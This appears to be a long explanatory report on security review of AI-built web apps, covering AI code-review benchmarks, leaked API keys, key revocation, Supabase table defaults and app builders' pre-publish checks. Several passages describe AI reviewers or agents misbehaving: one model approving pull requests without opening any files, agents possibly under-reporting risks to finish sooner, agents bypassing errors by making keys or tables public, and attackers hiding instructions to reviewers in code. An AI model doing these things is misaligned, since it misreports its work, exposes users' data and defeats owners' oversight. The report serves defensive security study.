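The function `loadConversation` uses Supabase's secret key, so the database's row-level security doesn't apply. Anyone with an account can read another user's conversation by changing the `id` in the URL. No line of the code contains a secret or calls a dangerous function. Lovable's 2025 scan, which checked only whether a table had an access rule, would have passed this application too, because the rule exists even though the server bypasses it.

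### How a model reviews code

A model usually reviews code as an agent that chooses which files to open. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a test at Airbnb in which the agent had up to 60 turns to read files, list folders or search for file names. For reviews of existing code, its instructions were to map where outside data enters, follow that data to sensitive operations, and verify that every entry point had a working access check.

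On the history route, such an agent would trace `id` from the URL into the database query. It could then detect that the code uses `user` only to check whether someone has signed in, not to limit which conversation the query returns.

Many AI reviewers look only at a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project. This is faster, but a flaw may depend on code that the pull request doesn't change. For example, if the new code calls `loadConversation`, which is defined in an older file, a reviewer that never opens that file can't detect that the function's query bypasses the database's rules.

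Some systems try to confirm a finding by attacking the application. For example, a test might sign in with one account and request a conversation that belongs to another. These attacks can also test database rules that aren't in the repository.

### The audit of 200 applications

Deng and colleagues used this process to audit 200 live applications and found vulnerabilities in 91% of them. Two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex), each audited every application twice, once with OpenAI's security instructions and once with a popular community set.

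| Step | What remained | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Four audits of each application | 11,150 reports | |
| Merging duplicates and excluding flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 candidates | 9,025 |
| Automatic validation | 1,287 candidates | 838 |
| Review by two people | 1,186 vulnerabilities | 101 |

The count fell from 11,150 to 2,125 mostly because the four audits often reported the same flaw in different words, not because of false alarms. The later steps are a better measure of accuracy. A validation agent checked whether a user's input could reach the vulnerable code, looked for protections along the way, and tried to build a harmless test against the live site. It rejected 39% of the candidates.

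Two authors with security expertise then examined each remaining candidate and rejected 7.8%. Software therefore made 89% of the rejections after merging. Each of the two still had to check an average of 6.4 candidates per application against the code and the live site. They saw only the candidates that the validation agent had kept, so their review doesn't show how many of the 838 candidates the agent rejected were real.

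In one of two checks for missed flaws, Deng and colleagues ran the system on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application, and it found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities. It would probably find a smaller share in unfamiliar code, because solutions to Juice Shop are widely available and the models may have learned them in training. However, some of the flaws became public after the training ended.

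In the other check, two outside researchers audited 20 of the repositories without seeing the system's reports and found nothing it had missed. The paper reports a miss rate below 15%, using a rule that divides three by the sample size. Because the sample was made up of repositories, this limit applies to the share of repositories where such researchers would find a flaw the system missed. It doesn't show that the system found at least 85% of all flaws, some of which the researchers may also have missed.

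The audits used 2.85 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 128 hours of computing time, or about 14 million tokens and 39 minutes per application. A single review by one agent uses much less.

### Products and their makers' figures

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security*, pattern matching with fixed rules catches exposed passwords but often misses broken access control. Claude Code Security follows data through an application, then has the model recheck each finding by trying to prove or disprove it. It can also propose a repair, which a person has to approve, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

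OpenAI's Codex Security works from a threat model, a description of what an application does and where attacks could come from. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* explains that the tool tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and, if the owner sets this up, against the running system. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during testing. A fall from 80% to 35% and one from 10% to 4% would both fit that description, so buyers can't tell from this figure how many false alarms to expect.

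GitHub added security reviews to its Copilot app in July 2026, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*

### Catch rates, false alarms and cost

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Running as agents, the models could read the whole repository but had no description of the flaw. A finding counted only if it correctly explained the cause.

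| Reviewer | Flaws found | Estimated cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex Security | 47.5% | $3.74 | 7.3 |

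The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. Price is a poor guide to quality, since Claude Opus 5.5 found more than twice as many flaws as MiniMax M3 at about an eighth of the cost.

In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who followed such a report might fix the wrong problem and consider the file safe.

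Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. That could be a reasonable trade if it also raised fewer false alarms, but the study didn't measure precision. The study also ran Codex Security only as a static scan of each change, without tests against a running system. A security program from Anthropic raised Claude Opus 5.5's catch rate by 7.7 points, at about ten times the median cost.

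All nine projects are written in C, C++ or Rust, and many of their flaws are memory errors that JavaScript programmers rarely face. On average, the models found nearly three quarters of the memory flaws but only about half of the logic errors, which are more like a missing access check.

The Airbnb test is more relevant to access rules, because many of its flaws were authorization mistakes. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri collected vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed. They gave each model either the pull request that introduced the flaw or the repository from just before the fix.

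| Model | Found in the pull request (40 flaws) | Found in the repository (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

Much of the gap between the columns comes from the instructions. The agent was told not to report doubtful findings in pull requests, but to search thoroughly in the repository task. That search started from a list of files, so a scan of a large repository without one might find less. Each model ran only once, on few flaws, so most of the differences between models could be chance.

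On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a new parameter or an edited configuration file. Adding `VITE_` to the name of the chat page's setting is the same kind of change. Newer models may look more carefully, but an empty report alone doesn't show whether the reviewer opened any files.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged code that let callers bypass authorization but described it as an unusual coding approach. GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use the same code to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

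Neither test measured how many false alarms the models raised. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) measured this using 26 deliberately insecure Python applications, which contained 676 known vulnerabilities and 120 traps (safe code that looks dangerous).

| Scanner | Type | Recall | Precision | Cost per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialized AI scanner | 80.9% | 38.8% | $25 |
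| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 49.8% | 78.5% | $83 |
| Grok 4.20 | General model | 26.3% | 92.7% | $84 |
| Semgrep | Pattern rules | 17.5% | 20.5% | Varies |
| SonarQube | Pattern rules | 6.5% | 61.1% | Varies |

At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could scan a typical 8,254-line application from Deng and colleagues' collection for about $7. Roughly one in five of its reports would be false, and it would miss half the flaws. Ordinary applications have fewer vulnerabilities per line than these practice ones, so the share of false reports would probably be higher.

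Pellew and Raza, who developed Kolega.Dev, rank scanners by a score that weights recall far more than precision. Their product ranks first by that score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first when recall and precision are weighted equally. Most general models score much higher than pattern rules under either weighting.

### Hard-coded and client-side secrets

AI models have the smallest advantage over pattern tools when looking for secrets. Pellew and Raza found pattern tools competitive only on flaws with a recognizable form, such as hard-coded secrets. General models found 95% of SQL injection flaws, compared with 32% for pattern tools.

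The only figures for keys in finished bundles come from Gorijala. Claude Opus 4.7 found 166 of the 194 credentials in the scanner comparison, more than any of the nine scanners, and raised 30 false alarms. But Claude had helped compile the list of 194, so it was unlikely to miss any except those that people added later. Its recall of 85.6% is therefore an upper limit.

Models can also raise false alarms about the recommended way of storing keys. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that open-source models very commonly flagged as a hard-coded secret the dotenv pattern, in which a server program reads its keys from a `.env` file. They also flagged `calendar.MONDAY`, a constant in Python's standard library. A user who sees many such false warnings may dismiss a valid one about a `VITE_` setting.

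Combining pattern matching with AI models seems to work better than using either alone. *Argus* (2025) describes a system that treats a pattern match as evidence, then has agents judge from the surrounding code whether the string is a real secret or a placeholder. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) cites earlier work that used a similar combination on source code and reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of about 0.985. It also cites SecretLoc, by Alecci and colleagues, which used models to find OpenAI keys that pattern scanners had missed in Android apps.

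None of these results shows how often a reviewer would catch the chat page's mistake from the source code alone. The code contains the necessary clues: the `VITE_` prefix, the call from browser code and the option `dangerouslyAllowBrowser`. A model that applies Vite's rule could identify the problem without seeing the key, which a pattern scanner looking for keys can't do.

### Can a model review its own work?

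Adding "review your changes" to a coding request barely helped in the replay experiment. Models do much better when the review is a separate task. In *Broken by Default*, models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical checker had proved vulnerable, and recognized the problem in 70 (78.7%).

That result may overstate how well models detect flaws, because every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that labeled all code insecure would have scored 100%. Still, it is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that agents often recognize flaws in code they have just written, and it supports making the review a separate request.

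It is less clear whether the reviewer should also be a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session and in the original conversation had almost the same F1 score (28.6% and 27.1%), but a repeated review in the original conversation scored 21.7%.

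Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That mixed pair was among the best of the possible pairings, though, and it was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. On the code alone, however, Claude's fresh sessions had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4. The planted errors were mostly general mistakes, and few were about security.

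How many errors a review finds also depends partly on chance. In three rounds of fresh reviews with the same instructions, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. A review is therefore worth running twice, even with only one model.

More reviewers can't remove the blind spots that models share. In the test by Yang and colleagues, all eight models together missed 23 of the 265 flaws, far more than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. At Airbnb, all three models consistently missed four kinds of problem:

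- flaws in business logic and ways to exhaust a resource
- known vulnerabilities in outside libraries
- replies that include fields meant only for internal use
- input that passes through many services before it does harm

A chat proxy with no per-user spending limit belongs in the first group. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest that the models and their instructions focused on authorization, so a user should ask about spending limits explicitly.

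### How far to rely on AI review

For someone who can't read code, the alternative to an AI review is often no review. A model can examine every change within minutes, often for less than a dollar, and can review long changes without fatigue. Human reviewers also miss flaws, as the experiments with planted flaws showed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should replace human inspection.

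The same paper raises serious objections to its own proposal. A person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model may simply approve it. If related models write and review the code, the reviewer may miss the flaws that the writer tends to produce. An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. The paper's main remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents to agree before approving a change. That would catch more flaws, but each added reviewer can block a safe change, and agreement means little if the models all miss the same flaws.

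Jha and colleagues find that most proposed defenses for vibe coding depend on a model's judgment. But the owner of a web application can test for many risks directly, without relying on that judgment. If a reviewer reports that strangers can read the `messages` table, the owner can confirm or refute this with one signed-out request. Even when the reviewer reports nothing, the owner should make that request and search the bundle for keys.

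An AI review is most useful for finding places to test. The user can open a new session, preferably with another company's model, and ask for a list of every server route and database table, who may use each one, and which line or rule enforces that limit. For the history route, the reviewer would have to name the line that limits users to their own conversations, but the code has no such line.

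## Revoking exposed keys and changing defaults

Deleting the `VITE_` line and republishing the chat page gives new visitors a bundle without the key, but anyone who saved the old key can still use it until the owner revokes it. Copies may also remain in caches and web archives, so Demir and colleagues count removal without revocation as only a partial repair.

### Four steps after finding a key

The owner should first revoke the key at the service that issued it. Revoking it stops the chat at once, which is probably why some people put this step off. But someone spent about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes with one of the stolen Gemini keys, and building a proxy can easily take longer than that. If the key also runs something that must stay up, such as a shop's checkout, the owner can issue a second key, switch the checkout to it and then revoke the exposed one in one sitting.

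The new key belongs on the server, behind a proxy, in the setting `OPENAI_API_KEY`. If the owner pastes it into the old `VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY` setting, the next build will publish it too. The owner should delete the old setting from `.env` and from the hosting service's settings page, then rebuild the site and search the bundle again.

The provider's usage logs can show whether anyone else used the key. The owner should check them from the day the first bundle with the key went online until the key was revoked. The chat page calls only one model, so any charge for a different model came from somebody else. If a thief used the same model, the logs may still show far more requests than the page's visitors could have made. With a more powerful key, such as one for AWS, the owner should also look for any accounts and keys the thief created, because those keep working after the first key is revoked.

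The last step is to remove the old key from the code and its history. The chat page's key was never in Git, so deleting the setting is enough there. If a key was in a commit, the tool `git filter-repo` can replace it throughout the history:

```sh
git filter-repo --replace-text keys-to-remove.txt
```

Rewriting the history gives later commits new identifiers, so colleagues have to download the repository again. It also doesn't remove the key from copies that strangers have already made. This step can wait because the key has already been revoked, but it is still worth doing because scanners may otherwise keep reporting the key.

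Replacing the publishable key does not secure an open database table. The owner has to close the table and then cancel every credential stored in it, including login tokens like Moltbook's.

### What owners did when researchers told them

Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the sites and scripts where they had found working keys. They used contact addresses from the sites' security pages and standard ones such as `security@`, and 58% of the 9,746 emails bounced. The notices reached 1,729 sites, two of which opted out, leaving 1,727 to monitor. Each email included the name of the service, the start of the key, and the URL where it appeared, and suggested removing and revoking the key. They sent a reminder a week later.

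| Days after the first email | Exposures still on the sites | Keys still active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 | 706 | 865 |
| 172 | 1,019 | 660 |

The starting totals differ, probably because three services blocked the team's requests to check keys. In two weeks, exposures fell by 50% but active keys by only 26%. The study had no control group of owners who weren't emailed. But when owners got no notice, only about 10% of exposed keys disappeared in their first month, so the emails probably caused most of the early removals.

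Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within the two weeks, but only one Telegram key and one Bitly key. Exposures of OpenAI keys fell by 71%, the largest drop for any service. But OpenAI was also among the services whose keys site owners often removed without revoking, the incomplete repair described above for the chat page.

Demir and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. Some owners may believe that removing the key is enough. Others may consider it harmless because it is unused or can only read public data. Others may use the same key in several places, which makes it hard to revoke. Both the most and the least popular sites revoked keys less often than sites of middling popularity. The third reason fits the result for the most popular sites, while the least popular may lack the staff or knowledge to revoke keys.

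Between day 14 and day 172, the number of exposures rose by 313. The paper attributes this to accidental re-exposure rather than negligence, since owners kept revoking keys during that time. This is plausible because if an owner deletes a key from the live site but leaves it in the build settings, the next build puts it back. But the team didn't trace how the keys returned, and the later figure comes from a single scan. Some of the apparent removals on day 14 may also have been pages that didn't load properly.

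Secrets in code last even longer. GitGuardian rechecked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Owners therefore cancelled fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials during that year. Some of these keys may belong to abandoned projects and give access to little, but an attacker can try them all with almost no effort.

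### Revocation and limits by the provider

Many owners don't revoke exposed keys even after a warning, so providers could revoke them instead. Demir and colleagues report that Google Cloud and Azure already respond to some public leaks by disabling the key or notifying its owner. They also found that exposures of AWS and Azure keys ended sooner than those of Slack and Bitly keys, and they mention automatic revocation as one possible cause. They did not test that explanation, and owners of cloud accounts may just be more careful.

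Automatic revocation can break a working application without warning. It would also disable keys that their owners published on purpose, such as the AWS key that can only add records to one data stream. It helps only if the provider finds the key, and a provider that searched only public repositories would not find the chat page's key.

Limiting a key's permissions reduces the damage a leak can do before anyone finds it, but owners don't always set those limits well. One developer, whose firmware runs in radio transmitters for drones and toys, told Demir and colleagues that an exposed GitHub key could only read public repositories. The developer then checked, found that the key had full access, and revoked it. The team therefore recommends that providers issue keys with minimal permissions and make owners add more explicitly. It counts 22 owners' replies as support for this recommendation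 but has not tested it.

Supabase offers such limits on the access tokens that let programs and agents manage projects. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that since October owners have been able to give an agent a token limited to chosen projects, read-only access, and a period of up to a year. In August, connecting an agent through MCP still required a token with full access. The new tokens are less convenient because an owner who chooses the wrong permissions has to delete the token and create another.

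Spending limits also contain the damage, but they cut off legitimate users when the account reaches the limit. They help someone who has never thought about stolen keys only if the provider turns them on by default.

Where secret and publishable keys have different prefixes, a simpler safeguard is to check the prefix. One site owner told Demir and colleagues that customers had been pasting Stripe secret keys into a field meant for publishable ones. The site now rejects any key of the wrong type.

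### Supabase's new default for tables

Supabase's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the plan to stop exposing new tables through the company's data interface by default. In October, it still gave October 30, 2026 as the date for existing projects. The change has taken effect for new projects; a June 10 software update recorded by Coveralls (2026) calls it "the new cloud default". Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026) lists updates through November 13, but none reports a delay or confirms the October step.

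Supabase explains that a person used to review each database change and turn on row-level security for new tables. Agents and scripts now create many tables without anyone reading the change. Agents create 60% of new Supabase databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

Some existing software will break. In *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), Firerun expects problems with old scripts and templates that create tables without a grant. These fail with a visible error, which Firerun considers better than silently exposing data.

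That error may lead an agent to reopen the table. If a signed-out visitor's browser requests a new `messages` table, the reply includes the statement that would make the request work:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON public.messages TO anon;
```

Supabase includes this hint so that agents can correct themselves. But an agent that runs this line without turning on row-level security lets strangers read every message. That would be the same kind of repair as adding `VITE_` to the chat page's setting. Supabase recommends writing the grant, the row-level security command and the policies together, and its instructions for agents include the grant step. It also publishes commands for undoing the change, which someone in a hurry to fix a broken app could run. Those commands give signed-out visitors full grants on every table in the schema.

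Existing tables keep their old grants, so the change doesn't close the 16,326 databases that UpGuard found open in September. Repeating UpGuard's test on projects created before and after May 30 would help show whether the new default works.

Supabase made a related change to its older `anon` key earlier in the year. Under the schedule in Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), the key stopped giving strangers a description of the database's structure by April 8. An attacker now has to guess table names or find them in the bundle, which is a small obstacle when the chat page's code contains the table name `messages`.

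### Builds and app builders that check before publishing

Like Gorijala, Demir and colleagues recommend builds that stop when they find a secret, and they cite replies from 20 owners in support. They also recommend that build tools treat every setting as secret unless the developer declares it public, and stop with a prominent warning if browser code uses an undeclared one. In that case, Vite gives the browser code `undefined` without explanation. A clear warning might have made the assistant reconsider, but the assistant could also have declared the key public to get past the error. A scan of the finished bundle would check for secrets either way.

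v0, an app builder from the hosting company Vercel, blocks publication when it finds exposed secrets or a misused `NEXT_PUBLIC_` setting. Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* reports that it blocked over 17,000 insecure deployments in a single month. Exposed API keys were among the most common problems. The figure also covers other flaws, and Vercel doesn't report how many of the blocks were false alarms.

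Checks that rely on a setting's name are likely to raise false alarms. For example, reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, uses a site key that has to be in the browser. A check that rejects any public setting with `KEY` in its name would block a harmless app, and a user who can't read code would have trouble distinguishing that alarm from a real one.

Other builders also check apps before publication, but their checks cover different things:

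| Builder | Check before publishing | If the check finds a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | Automatic, including exposed keys | v0 blocks publication. |
| Lovable | Automatic for database rules, but not for keys in code | The user can publish anyway unless an administrator has turned on blocking. |
| Replit | Automatic security scan | A setting determines whether Replit blocks publication. |
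| Bolt | Only if the user turns it on | Bolt offers to fix the problem and publish. |

Lovable's automatic checks cover database rules, packages with known flaws, and tools that an app makes available to AI assistants without requiring a login. They would now flag a table without row-level security, the mistake Palmer reported in 2025. Only the advanced checks find keys left in the code, and users have to start those themselves unless an Enterprise administrator schedules them. Lovable offers to move a key to its secret storage when a user pastes it into the chat. Blocking is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces.

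Speed seems to be the reason for having two levels. According to Lovable (2026), the automatic scan takes 10 to 15 seconds, replacing one that took several minutes, and the deep scan takes two to four minutes. An optional feature fixes simple problems automatically, but only makes changes that shouldn't break the app. Lovable also stores users' responses to earlier findings, and reports that this reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its own tests. That could mean fewer false alarms, but also fewer reminders of real problems that users wrongly dismissed.

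Replit's *Project Security Center* describes an additional light check for hard-coded secrets in the files its agent changes. A search for hard-coded keys alone would miss the chat page's key. Bolt recommends a security check before publishing. Paid plans offer a full audit of code and database, while free plans offer only the database check. Bolt's *Security that keeps up with you* explains that users have to turn on the review of every app before it goes live. Users who don't know the risk have little reason to turn it on.

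### Agents that must resolve the risks they name

The blocking rule that Deng and colleagues propose for such risks would also work for users who know nothing about security. They haven't tested it, but if it had led the agents in their replay experiment to fix the flaw in all 90 runs where they named the risk but left the flaw in place, the share of runs in which a flaw returned would have fallen from 25.8% to 20.5%.

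An agent might report fewer risks if staying silent lets it finish sooner, especially if its training rewards finished tasks. When it reports a risk that isn't real, work stops until someone overrules it, and a vibe coder is poorly placed to make that decision.

App builders could probably gain more by asking for production-ready code, a measure that Deng and colleagues did test. A builder could add that instruction to every request without involving the user. The number of features this would break is unknown.
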